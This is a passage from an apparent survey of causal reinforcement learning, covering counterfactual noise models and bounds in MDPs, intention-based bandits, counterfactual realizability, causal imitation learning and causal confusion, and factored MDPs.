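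To get a single answer, researchers often assume monotonicity, which here means the drug never prevents a recovery that would have happened without it. Under this assumption, the answer is 29%. The assumption may be reasonable for a particular drug, but we can't confirm it from the recovery rates.

The two models give the same average recovery rates. In the first, everyone who recovered untreated would also have recovered on the drug, so the overall rate with the drug is 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.29 ≈ 0.5. In the second, none of them would have, so the rate is 0.3 · 0 + 0.7 · 0.71 ≈ 0.5.

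### Replaying recorded episodes

*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) used this agreement to evaluate policies. Its method infers the noise behind each recorded episode, replays the episode with that noise and a new policy, and averages the returns. If the model is correct, this average equals the policy's ordinary value. Other researchers often call importance weighting "counterfactual", but it only reweights recorded outcomes, without inferring the noise behind them.

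The test was a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. Each level was a 10 × 10 grid with three boxes, and at each step every tile had a 90% chance of looking empty whatever it contained. An ordinary model-based method tested policies on new levels it generated, but these were often impossible to solve, so its estimates were poor. The counterfactual method inferred the level used in the recorded episode and ran the new policy there. Its error fell as it used more of the episode's 50 steps. Importance sampling had relative errors above 80%, because the recorded player moved at random. Policies trained on the inferred levels also did better than those trained on generated ones.

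The choice between shared and opposite luck hardly arises in Sokoban, because the main unknown is the starting layout, and given that layout, the rules determine where every move leads. Buesing and colleagues also gave the program the true rules and showed it the true levels while it learned to infer them. They warn that a program with poor inference could attribute something the environment caused to the agent's actions, and then overestimate how well other actions would have worked.

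### The Gumbel-max model

When transitions are random, the researcher has to choose a model of the noise. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible next states, in which the agent took the recorded action and reached state 2.

| Next state | Probability, recorded action | Probability, other action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 (observed) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

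One way to generate these outcomes is to lay the states end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability, and let a random number pick a point. If the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, reaching state 2 means the number was between 0.25 and 0.5, and the same number would have led to state 3 under the other action. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have led to state 4 instead. Both orders reproduce every probability in the table, so no data can distinguish between them.

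The switch to state 3 seems odd, because the other action makes state 3 less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such switches with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Let p be the probabilities under the recorded action and p′ those under the other action. After observing state i, the counterfactual outcome can be a different state j only if

p′(j) / p(j) > p′(i) / p(i)

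The ratio is 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4. The outcome could therefore have stayed at state 2 or changed to state 4, but not to state 3. With only two actions and two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity.

Stability alone does not determine how likely each permitted outcome is, so Oberst and Sontag propose a specific mechanism that satisfies it. For each possible next state, their Gumbel-max model draws an independent random number g from a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve. The next state is the one with the largest log p + g, which reproduces the probabilities p exactly. To compute a counterfactual, a program samples sets of g values that would have led to the observed state, replaces p with p′, and again picks the state with the largest sum.

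The probability that both actions lead to the same state i has a simple formula, which Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021) derive in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*:

1 / (1 + Σ max[p(j)/p(i), p′(j)/p′(i)]), summing over the other states j

In the example, this is 1/(1 + 1 + 1.2 + 2) = 0.19. Dividing by 0.25, the probability of state 2 under the recorded action, gives a 77% chance that the other action would also have led to state 2 and leaves a 23% chance that it would have led to state 4.

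### Finding a bad policy in a sepsis simulator

Oberst and Sontag used the model to look for mistakes in a learned policy. Their simulated sepsis patients had four vital signs and could receive antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. Patients went home once all four signs were normal and all treatment had stopped, and they died if three signs were abnormal at once. The simulated physicians could see every variable and chose the best action 95% of the time. The learner had 1,000 patient records that omitted diabetes status and glucose, which was one of the four vital signs.

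The policy learned from these records was worse than the physicians', but weighted importance sampling, simulation in the fitted MDP and counterfactual evaluation all gave it a higher estimated value. Counterfactual evaluation uses the same fitted MDP as the simulation, so it also has the errors caused by the missing variables.

Looking at individual patients was more useful. In 10% of the records, the patient died but the model predicted that the new policy would probably have saved them. For one such patient, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and the model predicted a quick discharge. Glucose problems were rare, so the model had learned that patients usually go home if the other three signs are normal and treatment stops. A physician with the full chart could see the mistake immediately.

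Counterfactuals can serve this purpose even if they are wrong, as long as they direct experts to the cases where the model makes surprising predictions. Simulating new patients could reveal the same flaw, but experts would have no charts to check those predictions against.

### Is the choice of model arbitrary?

Lorberbom and colleagues treat a noise model as a way of pairing the outcomes of different actions. In the example, the Gumbel-max model pairs state 2 with itself 77% of the time, although another stable model could do so every time. They prove that the Gumbel-max model does not always make the actual and counterfactual outcomes agree as often as possible, and that the highest possible rate of agreement is at most twice the Gumbel-max rate. They also prove that no single mechanism can maximise agreement for every pair of distributions over three outcomes.

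Their alternative is to train a mechanism for the task, for example to reduce the variance of an estimated treatment effect. This is sensible if the goal is an average effect, because every mechanism that fits the MDP gives the same average. It would be a poor way to settle the untreated patient's claim for compensation, because a low-variance answer is no more likely to be true.

Stability is also a stronger assumption than it looks. In the example with two actions that each succeed half the time, it implies the shared-luck model, because the probability of failure is the same under both actions. But suppose two drugs each cure a different half of all patients. Anyone for whom one drug failed would have recovered on the other, as in the opposite-luck model. This is medically plausible, but stability rules it out.

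*What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) points out that even randomised experiments usually can't refute a counterfactual, so the answer depends partly on the analyst's choices. The problem arises in robotics as well as medicine. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) notes that two models of a robot can match on every visible trajectory but differ on which hidden friction or contact produced it. They may then give different predictions of what another action would have done in the same episode.

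### Bounds on counterfactuals

An analyst who doesn't want to choose a model can compute the range of answers across all the models that fit. In *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, Haugh and Singal (2022) did this for processes with hidden states and applied it to breast cancer. They believe they were the first to bound counterfactuals in such models.

For an MDP, a complete noise model has to specify where every action would lead from every state. With 10 states and four actions, there are 10⁴⁰ possible patterns, too many to search directly. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the search reduces to short formulas. If the observed outcome had probability p, and the outcome of interest has probability q under the other action, then without further assumptions its counterfactual probability is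 between

max[0, (q − (1 − p)) / p] and min[1, q / p]

This formula holds whenever the two actions can't lead to the same state. It also holds when they can, if the analyst assumes nothing about stability. For the untreated patient, p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, which gives the 29% and 71% above.

These ranges are often too wide to be useful, so Lally and colleagues assume stability and add a condition called counterfactual monotonicity. It requires that observing an outcome not make it less likely under the other action, and that not observing a possible outcome not make it more likely. They introduced this condition because the Gumbel-max model can violate it. In one of their examples, the model raises a state's probability from 0.60 to 0.65 after the agent could have reached that state but did not.

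The four-state example shows how much each assumption contributes:

| Assumption | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Order 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stability | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Stability and counterfactual monotonicity | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 |

Lally and colleagues used their bounds to find the policy with the best worst-case value for a replayed episode. In a sepsis simulator, the average worst-case value was 1,660 for their policies and −85 for policies based on the Gumbel-max model. Their policies also had higher worst-case values in four other environments, which is expected because only their policies were designed for the worst case. For one sepsis patient who had died, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average across the permitted models, but neither policy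 reliably improved on what had happened.

The bounds are narrow when the environment is predictable. The average width of the bounds was 0.08 in a grid world where moves usually had the intended effect, compared with 0.55 in a version where they often did not.

The 2025 method requires the true transition probabilities. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) estimate the probabilities from data and put a confidence interval around each one. They also look for the smallest number of action changes that would have raised the expected return above a chosen level in every permitted model. In one episode, an agent in the grid world walked into a fire. Changing one action would have avoided the fire on most counterfactual paths, but no path would have reached the goal. With two changes, over 60% would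 have reached it. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed.

More data narrows counterfactual bounds only up to a point. In one test, the new policy's true value was 333. The bounds averaged 183 to 398 with 10,000 trajectories and 241 to 389 with a million. Even when the MDP was known exactly, they were 249 to 387. Someone who wanted only the policy's value could calculate it directly from that MDP.

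### The casino that exploits intentions

Some counterfactuals can guide actions and can also be tested by experiment. Bareinboim and colleagues' 2015 paper on bandits describes a casino with two slot machines whose payouts depend on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. Neither the gambler nor the learning program uses these facts, but both facts influence which machine the gambler wants to play.

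| Situation | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays | Gambler's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | 10% | 50% | Machine 1 |
| Sober, blinking | 50% | 10% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, no blinking | 40% | 20% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, blinking | 20% | 40% | Machine 1 |

The four situations are equally common. Gamblers who choose their own machine win 15% of the time on either one. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so the state sends inspectors, who assign gamblers to machines at random. Each machine then pays out 30% of the time, and the casino passes.

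A standard bandit algorithm runs into the same problem as the inspectors. It estimates the average payout of each machine under intervention, finds both to be 30%, and has nothing left to learn. But the gambler's intention contains information about the situation:

| Gambler intends to play | Wins on machine 1 | Wins on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 15% | 45% |
| Machine 2 | 45% | 15% |

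A gambler who always does the opposite of what they intended wins 45% of the time. Bareinboim and colleagues call the general rule the regret decision criterion. If x is the intended action, the agent should choose the action a that maximises

E[Y(a) | intended action = x]

With two machines, the agent can calculate these values from records of ordinary play and a randomised trial. Half the gamblers intend to play machine 1, and they win 15% of the time when they do. Gamblers assigned to machine 1 at random win 30% of the time. If z is the winning rate on machine 1 among those who wanted machine 2, then 0.30 = ½ · 0.15 + ½ · z, so z = 0.45. With more machines, there are too many unknowns for this calculation. The experimenter can instead stop people just before they act, record what they intended, and assign them a machine at random.

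### Is an intention just another piece of context?

An anonymous reviewer of the casino paper objected that the problem is "just" a contextual bandit if the program can measure the intention before the action. In their published reply, Bareinboim and colleagues agreed that a contextual bandit algorithm can solve the problem by treating the intention as context. They argued that their contribution was to separate the intended action from the executed one, which also shows how to use existing records. People in those records did what they intended, so the records give payouts only for following an intention.

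The objection seems right about the algorithm. Applying the rule means answering a what-if question, since the rule conditions on the agent's intention, which the agent knows before acting, and not on the outcome. Any learner that records the intention can estimate the answer by trying both actions, without modelling the noise. The causal analysis is still useful because it explains why researchers should record intentions, which a randomised trial would normally discard.

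A version of the clinic shows when this pays off. At the original clinic, the drug helps both kinds of patient, so the physician's intention should make no difference. Suppose instead that the drug lowers the recovery rate of mild patients from 0.8 to 0.6. Giving the drug to everyone and withholding it from everyone now both lead to a recovery rate of 0.55, and a simple trial would find no difference. Physicians still intend to give it to 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones, and the recovery rates are:

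| Physician intends to | With the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Give the drug | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Withhold it | 0.59 | 0.75 |

The best rule is to do what the physician intended, which gives a recovery rate of 0.63. A program that knew each patient's severity could reach 0.65, so knowing the physician's intention is almost as useful here as knowing the severity.

An intention helps only if it reflects relevant information that the learner doesn't otherwise have. A program usually learns nothing from its own planned action, because it can already use the inputs that produced the plan. Conditioning on intentions also means that, with ten actions, the learner has to estimate 100 averages instead of 10, and this extra effort is wasted if intentions are unrelated to rewards. People may also change their intentions once they know someone is recording them.

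### Which counterfactuals can an experiment sample?

Researchers had commonly assumed that experiments could produce data only for Pearl's first two levels. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) works out which counterfactual distributions an experimenter can physically sample. The test starts by listing every variable that nature must produce for one person. If the same variable appears under two different settings, no experiment can provide the sample, because each mechanism runs only once per person.

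The casino example passes this test because the experimenter needs only one intention and one payout from each gambler, and can record the intention before overriding it. The claim about the untreated patient fails because it requires that patient's outcome both with and without the drug. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) applies the test to a list of possible studies, and classes the joint outcome under two treatments as something an analyst can only assume, not measure in a trial.

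An experimenter can sample further counterfactuals by changing what one part of a system receives while leaving the rest unchanged. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses the term "counterfactual mediator" for an interface that makes this possible. Park and Lee (2026), in *Counterfactual Structural Causal Bandits*, give the example of a hospital where a patient's description of their symptoms goes to both a physician and an AI tool. A reporting form could remove exaggeration from the tool's version while the physician still hears the original. The hospital could then measure how patients do when the physician and the tool receive different reports.

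This would fail the test if the physician also read the tool's score, and the hospital wanted the physician's judgement to be based on a score from the original report while treatment otherwise used a score from the edited one. The tool would then have to produce two scores for the same patient. A hospital could do this by running the software twice, but it could not rerun a process in the patient's body in the same way.

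Park and Lee turn the counterfactuals that pass the test into bandit arms. An ordinary intervention sends the same value to everything a variable affects, while these arms can send different values along different arrows. Sending the same value everywhere is still an option, so the best of these arms is always at least as good as the best ordinary intervention.

In one of Park and Lee's examples, a variable w affects the reward directly and also through a chain of other variables. Apart from some noise, the reward is 1 if the two routes carry different values and 0 if they carry the same value. The best ordinary intervention sets w to 0 on both routes and gives an average reward of 0.24. Park and Lee report an average of 0.88 for sending 0 directly and 1 through the chain, though their equations give about 0.82.

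The larger number of arms would normally mean more exploration, so Park and Lee extend the method of minimal intervention sets to remove arms that are redundant or can never be best. Their approach requires the learner to know the causal diagram and have a physical way to control each route separately.

As with intentions, we can describe these arms without counterfactuals. If the hospital's diagram had separate variables for the report the physician receives and the report the tool receives, setting them to different values would be an ordinary intervention. The counterfactual description helps because it starts from the original diagram and shows which routes are worth separating.

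Such experiments can also help answer questions that no experiment can sample directly. Earlier identification results covered only passive records and ordinary experiments. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the theory to this new kind of data.

### When interventional knowledge is enough

Answering hindsight questions does not help an agent maximise its expected return in a known MDP. The transition probabilities and rewards determine the value of every policy, and both are the same under every noise model that fits the MDP. Replaying old episodes can still save data or computation when realistic starting situations are hard to invent, as in Sokoban.

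The counterfactual question can be tested if the luck lasts. Suppose that each patient in the first example has a coin that never changes. A clinic can then give treatment b to patients for whom treatment a failed. All of them will recover if the opposite-luck model is right, and none will if the shared-luck model is right. The question of what b would have done becomes an ordinary question about which treatment to give next. The coin is now a hidden part of the state, and the agent can learn about it as in any POMDP.

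Buesing and colleagues open with an example of this kind, in which Alice has taken one of two job offers and later wonders whether the other would have been better. What she learns about the two companies can improve a future choice because many of their qualities will still be the same.

Hindsight also matters when the objective depends on what would have happened under another action. Oberst and Sontag ask whether a new policy would have killed patients who survived under their physicians. For severe patients at the original clinic, the recovery rates are consistent with the drug harming nobody. They are also consistent with the drug preventing recovery in the 30% who would have recovered without it and curing another 50% who would not have. The difference doesn't matter if the hospital counts only recoveries, but if it considers causing a death worse than failing to prevent one, it can't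 decide whether to use the drug from the recovery rates alone.

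## Learning from a demonstrator who saw more

Sometimes a learner has records of what an expert did but not of the rewards. Drone footage of a highway shows how people drive, for example, but nobody has scored their driving. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that if the reward function is unknown, the records and a causal diagram together cannot identify the value of any policy. Imitation learning gets around this by assuming that the expert is good, and the learner tries to do at least as well.

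The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. The learner estimates how often the expert took each action in each recorded situation, then acts with the same frequencies. With enough data, cloning matches the expert's performance when the learner and the expert observe the same variables. It can fail if the expert saw more than the learner does.

### Copying without the expert's information

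Suppose an expert sees the result of a fair coin toss, U, and then chooses X, earning 1 if X = U and 0 otherwise. The expert always plays X = U, so it always earns 1. The records include the expert's choices, which are half heads and half tails, but not the coin tosses. An imitator that reproduces these frequencies matches the coin only half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average. More demonstrations would not help, and no other policy that can't see the coin would do better.

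If the coin is biased, the imitator can also do better than by copying the expert. When the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the expert plays heads 90% of the time by matching the coin. An imitator that plays heads equally often, but at random, earns 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82 on average, while always playing heads would earn 0.9.

The loss is smaller at the one-visit clinic, where cloning the physicians without seeing severity lowers the recovery rate only from 64.5% to 62.5%.

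### When copying works

In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) worked out when an imitator can match an expert who saw more. Their main example is the driver who reacts to a tail light that drone footage does not show. In their numerical version, the driver earns 1 and a clone earns 0.5, as in the coin example.

The π-backdoor criterion requires a set of variables Z that the imitator can see before it acts and that blocks every back-door path from the action to the reward. If such a set exists, the imitator can match the expert by copying P(action | Z). If none exists, no policy the imitator could compute from the records matches the expert in every environment that fits the diagram.

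The tail light rules out any such set because it affects both the driver's action and the reward. If it affected only the action, the imitator could copy the driver's reactions as if they were random, without losing reward. A missing input can also be harmless if its causes are visible. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who responds to car horns, which the imitator can't hear. The imitator can see the cars in front, behind and to the side, which determine when horns sound, so it can reproduce the driver's responses exactly. Without a side camera, it earns 0.5 again.

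This is the earlier back-door criterion with the added requirement that the imitator observe Z when it acts, because it has no recorded rewards to adjust.

Extra inputs can make the imitator worse. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on modified highway data, the records also showed whether a car in the left lane was braking. Its driver reacted to the same tail light and to the weather, which also affected the reward. An imitator that used this car's braking to infer the tail light therefore also reacted to the weather, which the expert had ignored. That imitator's reward distribution was 0.29 away from the expert's, compared with 0.002 for an imitator that used only the speed of the car in front.

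### Using outcomes to match or beat the expert

When the diagram rules out copying the expert's actions, the imitator may still be able to match the expert's performance by using the recorded probabilities. Zhang and colleagues look for a recorded outcome that carries all of the action's effect on the reward. If the analyst can identify how each policy affects this outcome, the imitator can reproduce the outcome's distribution instead of the expert's actions.

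The clinic where the drug is a pill is an example. Suppose the reward is unknown but depends only on whether the patient recovers. About 64% of the physicians' patients recover, and the front-door method estimates that 67% would recover if everyone got a prescription and 58% if nobody did. Prescribing to a random half of patients, as a clone would, gives a recovery rate of 62.5%. Prescribing to a random 63% matches the physicians' recovery rate, and therefore their average reward, whatever the reward function is.

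An imitator that knows something about the reward can do better than the expert. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour and then finds a good policy for it. Bareinboim and colleagues describe this as a game in which the learner picks a policy π and an opponent picks the reward function R, from a family of plausible ones, that makes π look worst compared with the expert:

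min over π of max over R of (expert's average R − average R under π)

If the result is zero or less, π does at least as well as the expert under every reward function in the family. At the pill clinic, it is enough to know that recovery is good. The solution is then to prescribe to everyone, which gives a recovery rate of 67%, higher than the physicians' rate.

Inverse reinforcement learning also fails if it ignores hidden causes. In the coin example, suppose the learner knows that matching is good and the records show whether each play matched. Every recorded play matched, whether heads or tails, so ordinary off-policy evaluation gives every policy a value of 1. The learner might then always play heads and earn 0.5. Bareinboim and colleagues avoid this by restricting the policy's inputs to a set that satisfies the condition for copying and has no redundant members, because the effects of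 all such policies are identified. The pill clinic doesn't meet that condition, but the front-door method identifies the effects there.

### Imitating a sequence of decisions

Kumor and colleagues extend the π-backdoor criterion to several actions. They check the actions from last to first, and before checking each one they replace the expert's later decisions in the diagram with the imitator's. An action passes if the imitator can observe a set Z that blocks its back-door paths, or if the action no longer affects the reward once the imitator controls the later actions.

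Suppose a driver knows from the start which of two exits to take and moves into the lane for it. Later a sign shows the correct exit, and the driver takes it. In the demonstrations, the lane and the sign each predict the exit perfectly. An imitator that doesn't know the destination has to guess the lane. It will be right half the time if it then takes the exit for that lane, but always right if it follows the sign and can still change lanes.

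The choice of inputs usually matters much less than in examples where a hidden variable determines everything, which can produce losses as large as 0.5. Kumor and colleagues drew 10,000 random models for a diagram with the same structure. The imitator's expected reward differed from the expert's by 0.26 percentage points on average when it used all available inputs, and by 0.04 when it used the correct ones.

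*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tests these ideas on much longer tasks. In one, an ant-like robot crosses a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. An imitator that relies on the compass steers into walls when the wind changes, so the causal methods do not use the compass.

This was not enough by itself. Cloning without the compass reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, but only 71% in a large one and 31% in a maze for a humanoid robot. Small errors gradually took the robot into situations the demonstrations did not cover.

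Tagor and colleagues therefore let the imitator practise. One of their methods gives a reward of 1 for every recorded expert step and 0 for every step the imitator takes, and learns a Q-function from both. This encourages the imitator to return to situations the expert visited. Their methods averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate, while methods that used every input had success rates near zero. The wind was different at test time, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of confounding from the effect of a changed environment. The imitator also can't see its orientation in this maze, so the exact condition for imitation fails and the theory does not guarantee the good result.

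Some influences hidden from the learner are hidden from the expert too. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) distinguish these from variables that only the expert saw. They use earlier parts of each trajectory as instruments to learn a policy when both kinds are present.

### Causal confusion

An imitator can also fail when it sees everything the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A neural network that learns from images of the road and the dashboard may brake only when the light is on. The same network learns to brake for pedestrians if the images don't show the dashboard.

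Suppose the driver brakes for 20 consecutive video frames in every 100. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first of these frames and the first frame after them, so it is 98% accurate on the demonstrations. But when the network drives, the light is off at the start, so the network never brakes.

Unlike the coin, the real reason for braking is visible to the learner. With enough varied data, the learner could discover that once it accounts for pedestrians, the light makes no difference. But only one braking frame in 20 shows a pedestrian with the light still off, so a network can almost ignore pedestrians and still predict braking well.

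De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs in five control tasks and games. The imitators then needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the imitator with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better but scored lower. An earlier study of driving in a realistic video game had found the same pattern when the input included the car's recent path:

| Input | Prediction error on new demonstrations | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
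|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.9 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 269.0 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to try policies that ignore different inputs. Since n inputs allow 2ⁿ possible selections, they train a single network on random selections instead of one network for each. They also give the network a list of the inputs included each time. They then run it with different selections, record the total reward of each episode, and use linear regression to estimate how much each input helps. As the estimates improve, they try promising selections more often, and finally keep the best one.

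This worked within tens of episodes on a simulated hopping robot and on MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, took about 1,500 episodes to do as well on the robot. For three Atari games, the researchers first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. In two of the games, their method did as well as an imitator that never had the extra input.

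However, the method needs rewards, which imitators often lack. The researchers also tried replacing rewards with questions to the expert about what to do in the situations where the selections disagreed most. This helped on the two control tasks but not on Atari. Both versions also need inputs that separate causes from irrelevant details. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

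The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find out which inputs to hide from the imitator. It needs neither rewards nor expert queries. On two simple control tasks, its imitator performed nearly as well as one whose confusing inputs the researchers had removed by hand.

### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

If a hidden variable persists, an imitator with a memory can learn about it from earlier results. But its memory also contains its own actions, which can mislead it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) analyses this problem in sequence models, which predict each item in a sequence from the items before it. Such a model can act by sampling from its own predictions, as language models do when they generate text.

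Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. When it has to act, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it opens each box with probability ½. Suppose it picks box 1. In the records, the expert opened box 1 only when it held the prize, so

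P(prize in box 1 | opened box 1) = (½ · 1) / (½ · 1 + ½ · 0) = 1

The model now predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is ½. The expert's choice was evidence about the boxes because the expert knew what was in them, but the model's choice was random. The repair is to treat the model's own action as an intervention:

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = P(prize in box 1) = ½

The model should still learn from what it finds in the box, but not from the fact that it chose to open it.

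The error does more damage when more decisions follow. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) adapts an example with five slot machines from Ortega and colleagues. One machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%.

Suppose an imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. This result is a third as likely if machine 3 is the best as it is if another machine is, so the probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to 8%. But the expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. A model that treats its own choice as the expert's therefore doubles the odds, and its probability for machine 3 rises to 33%. If the model kept playing machine 3, that probability would keep rising even if it lost every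 time.

Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 rounds with this fault, and two of them settled on a wrong machine. In one, the model played the same wrong machine 19 times, though that machine paid out only five times. When the model treated its past actions as interventions, all three runs came to favour the best machine. The corrected policy is a form of Thompson sampling: the model samples a guess about which machine is best, then does what the expert would do if that guess were right.

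A program that prescribes drugs could have the same fault. Suppose half of patients have a severe illness and half a mild one, and severity doesn't change between visits. At each visit, physicians give the drug to 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, and the charts contain no other clue to severity. A program that learns to continue these charts gives the drug to a random half of new patients. At the next visit, it treats its own earlier prescription as evidence that the patient has a 90% chance of being a severe case, so it prescribes the drug again with probability 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82.

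According to Vuorio and colleagues, the fault is large when the expert's choices reveal much more about the hidden variable than the results do. If the results are very informative, they soon outweigh the false evidence.

Ordinary training on demonstrations produces the fault because every action in them was the expert's. Ortega and colleagues instead let the model act during training, while the expert says at each step what to do. The model learns from the expert's answer, but the episode continues with the model's own action, so the histories it learns from contain actions that carry no hidden information.

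This requires an expert who is available throughout training. Vuorio and colleagues replace the expert's answers with exploration. The imitator acts in the environment to learn how the hidden variable affects events, then uses this to infer the variable's value in each demonstration and learn what the expert does for each value. The method assumes that the hidden variable stays fixed within an episode. Vuorio and colleagues also prove that demonstrations alone can be enough, but the proof assumes infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length, in which every action is taken infinitely often in every state.

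Ortega and colleagues extend their argument to language models. If someone asks a model what is on a menu, it may guess cheeseburgers and then treat its own sentence as evidence that the menu includes them. They support this with an imagined conversation, not an experiment. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar name for a different problem, false answers that a model gives with high confidence. Neither work measures how strongly current language-model agents treat their own actions as evidence. Agents also trained by reinforcement learning on the results of their own actions may do so less than models trained only on other people's text.

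One could test this by having an agent guess something that only the user knows, such as which of two files contains an error, and then asking the agent how likely its guess is to be right. Without new information, it should be no more confident than before it guessed. If the user had named the same file, it would be reasonable for the agent to become more confident.

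## Using causal structure to learn faster and to transfer

Most of the methods so far treat the state as a single object, so a learner has to find out separately what follows each state. In many environments, though, each part of the state depends on only some of the others. A patient's temperature tomorrow probably depends on today's temperature, the infection and the medicine, but not on the patient's eyesight. A learner that knows this needs less data. If something in the environment changes, the learner may also have to relearn only the part that changed.

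### Splitting the state into variables

A state made up of 20 yes-or-no variables can take 2²⁰, or about a million, values. A full transition table for one action needs a probability for every pair of current and next states, about 1.1 trillion numbers. Suppose instead that each variable's next value depends on only three current variables, its parents, and that the variables change independently given the current state. Each variable then needs one probability for each of the 2³ = 8 combinations of its parents' values, so 20 · 8 = 160 numbers are enough to specify the whole table. An MDP with this structure is called a factored MDP.

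Both assumptions matter. If the variables changed independently but each depended on all 20 current values, the model would still need about 21 million numbers.

Each recorded step also provides an example for each of the 20 variables. If the combinations of parents' values are equally common, 1,000 steps give about 125 examples for each of the 160 probabilities. The same 1,000 steps would cover at most 0.1% of the rows in the full table.

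Bareinboim and colleagues suggest that this modularity could also greatly reduce the computation that reinforcement learning requires. That gain is less certain, because dependence spreads over time. If each variable has three parents, its value two steps from now can depend on nine current variables, and its value three steps from now can depend on all 20. The Q-function may therefore depend on the whole state even though the transition model is simple. Planning becomes much easier if most variables are irrelevant. For example, if only five variables affect the reward, directly or through one another, dropping the rest leaves 32 states instead of about a million.

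Parts of the state sometimes don't interact for a while, as when two robot arms work at separate tables. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a 2020 method that uses this to create extra training data. From 100 recorded steps, it could pair every movement of the left arm with every movement of the right, giving 10,000 joint steps. These are less informative than 10,000 real steps because they contain only 100 movements of each arm. Researchers call them counterfactual transitions, but creating them doesn't require knowing what would have happened in a particular past case, since it is enough that neither arm affects the other.

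Causal structure can also speed up relearning. Suppose a cause and its effect have ten possible values each. A causal model stores the distribution of the cause (9 free numbers) and the distribution of the effect given the cause (90). If only the distribution of the cause changes, the learner has to update 9 numbers. A model that instead stores the distribution of the effect and the distribution of the cause given the effect will usually have to update all 99. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) found that the causal model adapts faster by a large factor when an intervention changes the cause. If the link between cause and effect changes instead, the causal model has to update 90 numbers, and most of this advantage disappears.

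### Learning the structure from interaction

Learning a causal diagram is easier in an MDP than in a typical dataset, because the order of events determines the direction of the arrows. With 20 variables and an action, the learner only has to decide which of the 21 · 20 = 420 possible arrows from one step to the next exist.

An agent can find out which variables an action affects by choosing the action at random in similar states and comparing what happens to each variable next. To find the other arrows in the causal graph, it can use a conditional independence test, which checks whether a current variable still helps to predict a later one once the action and all other current variables are known. This test works only if the data are varied enough. If a robot always switches on a lamp when it opens a door, for example, no one could tell from its records whether the door or the lamp lets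 the cat out.

Another approach is to learn the arrows and the transition model together. The model in *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a matrix with a probability for every possible arrow, and one function per variable. The program samples a diagram using these probabilities, and each function predicts its variable from that variable's parents in the diagram. Training can then raise the probability of arrows that help prediction.

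A single causal diagram may describe an environment poorly if the causal structure depends on the situation. For example, a robot arm can move a cup only when touching it. A diagram that covers every situation needs an arrow from the arm to every object it could touch, so it may leave out few arrows. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) therefore tests methods in an environment where the diagram changes with the state of the objects.

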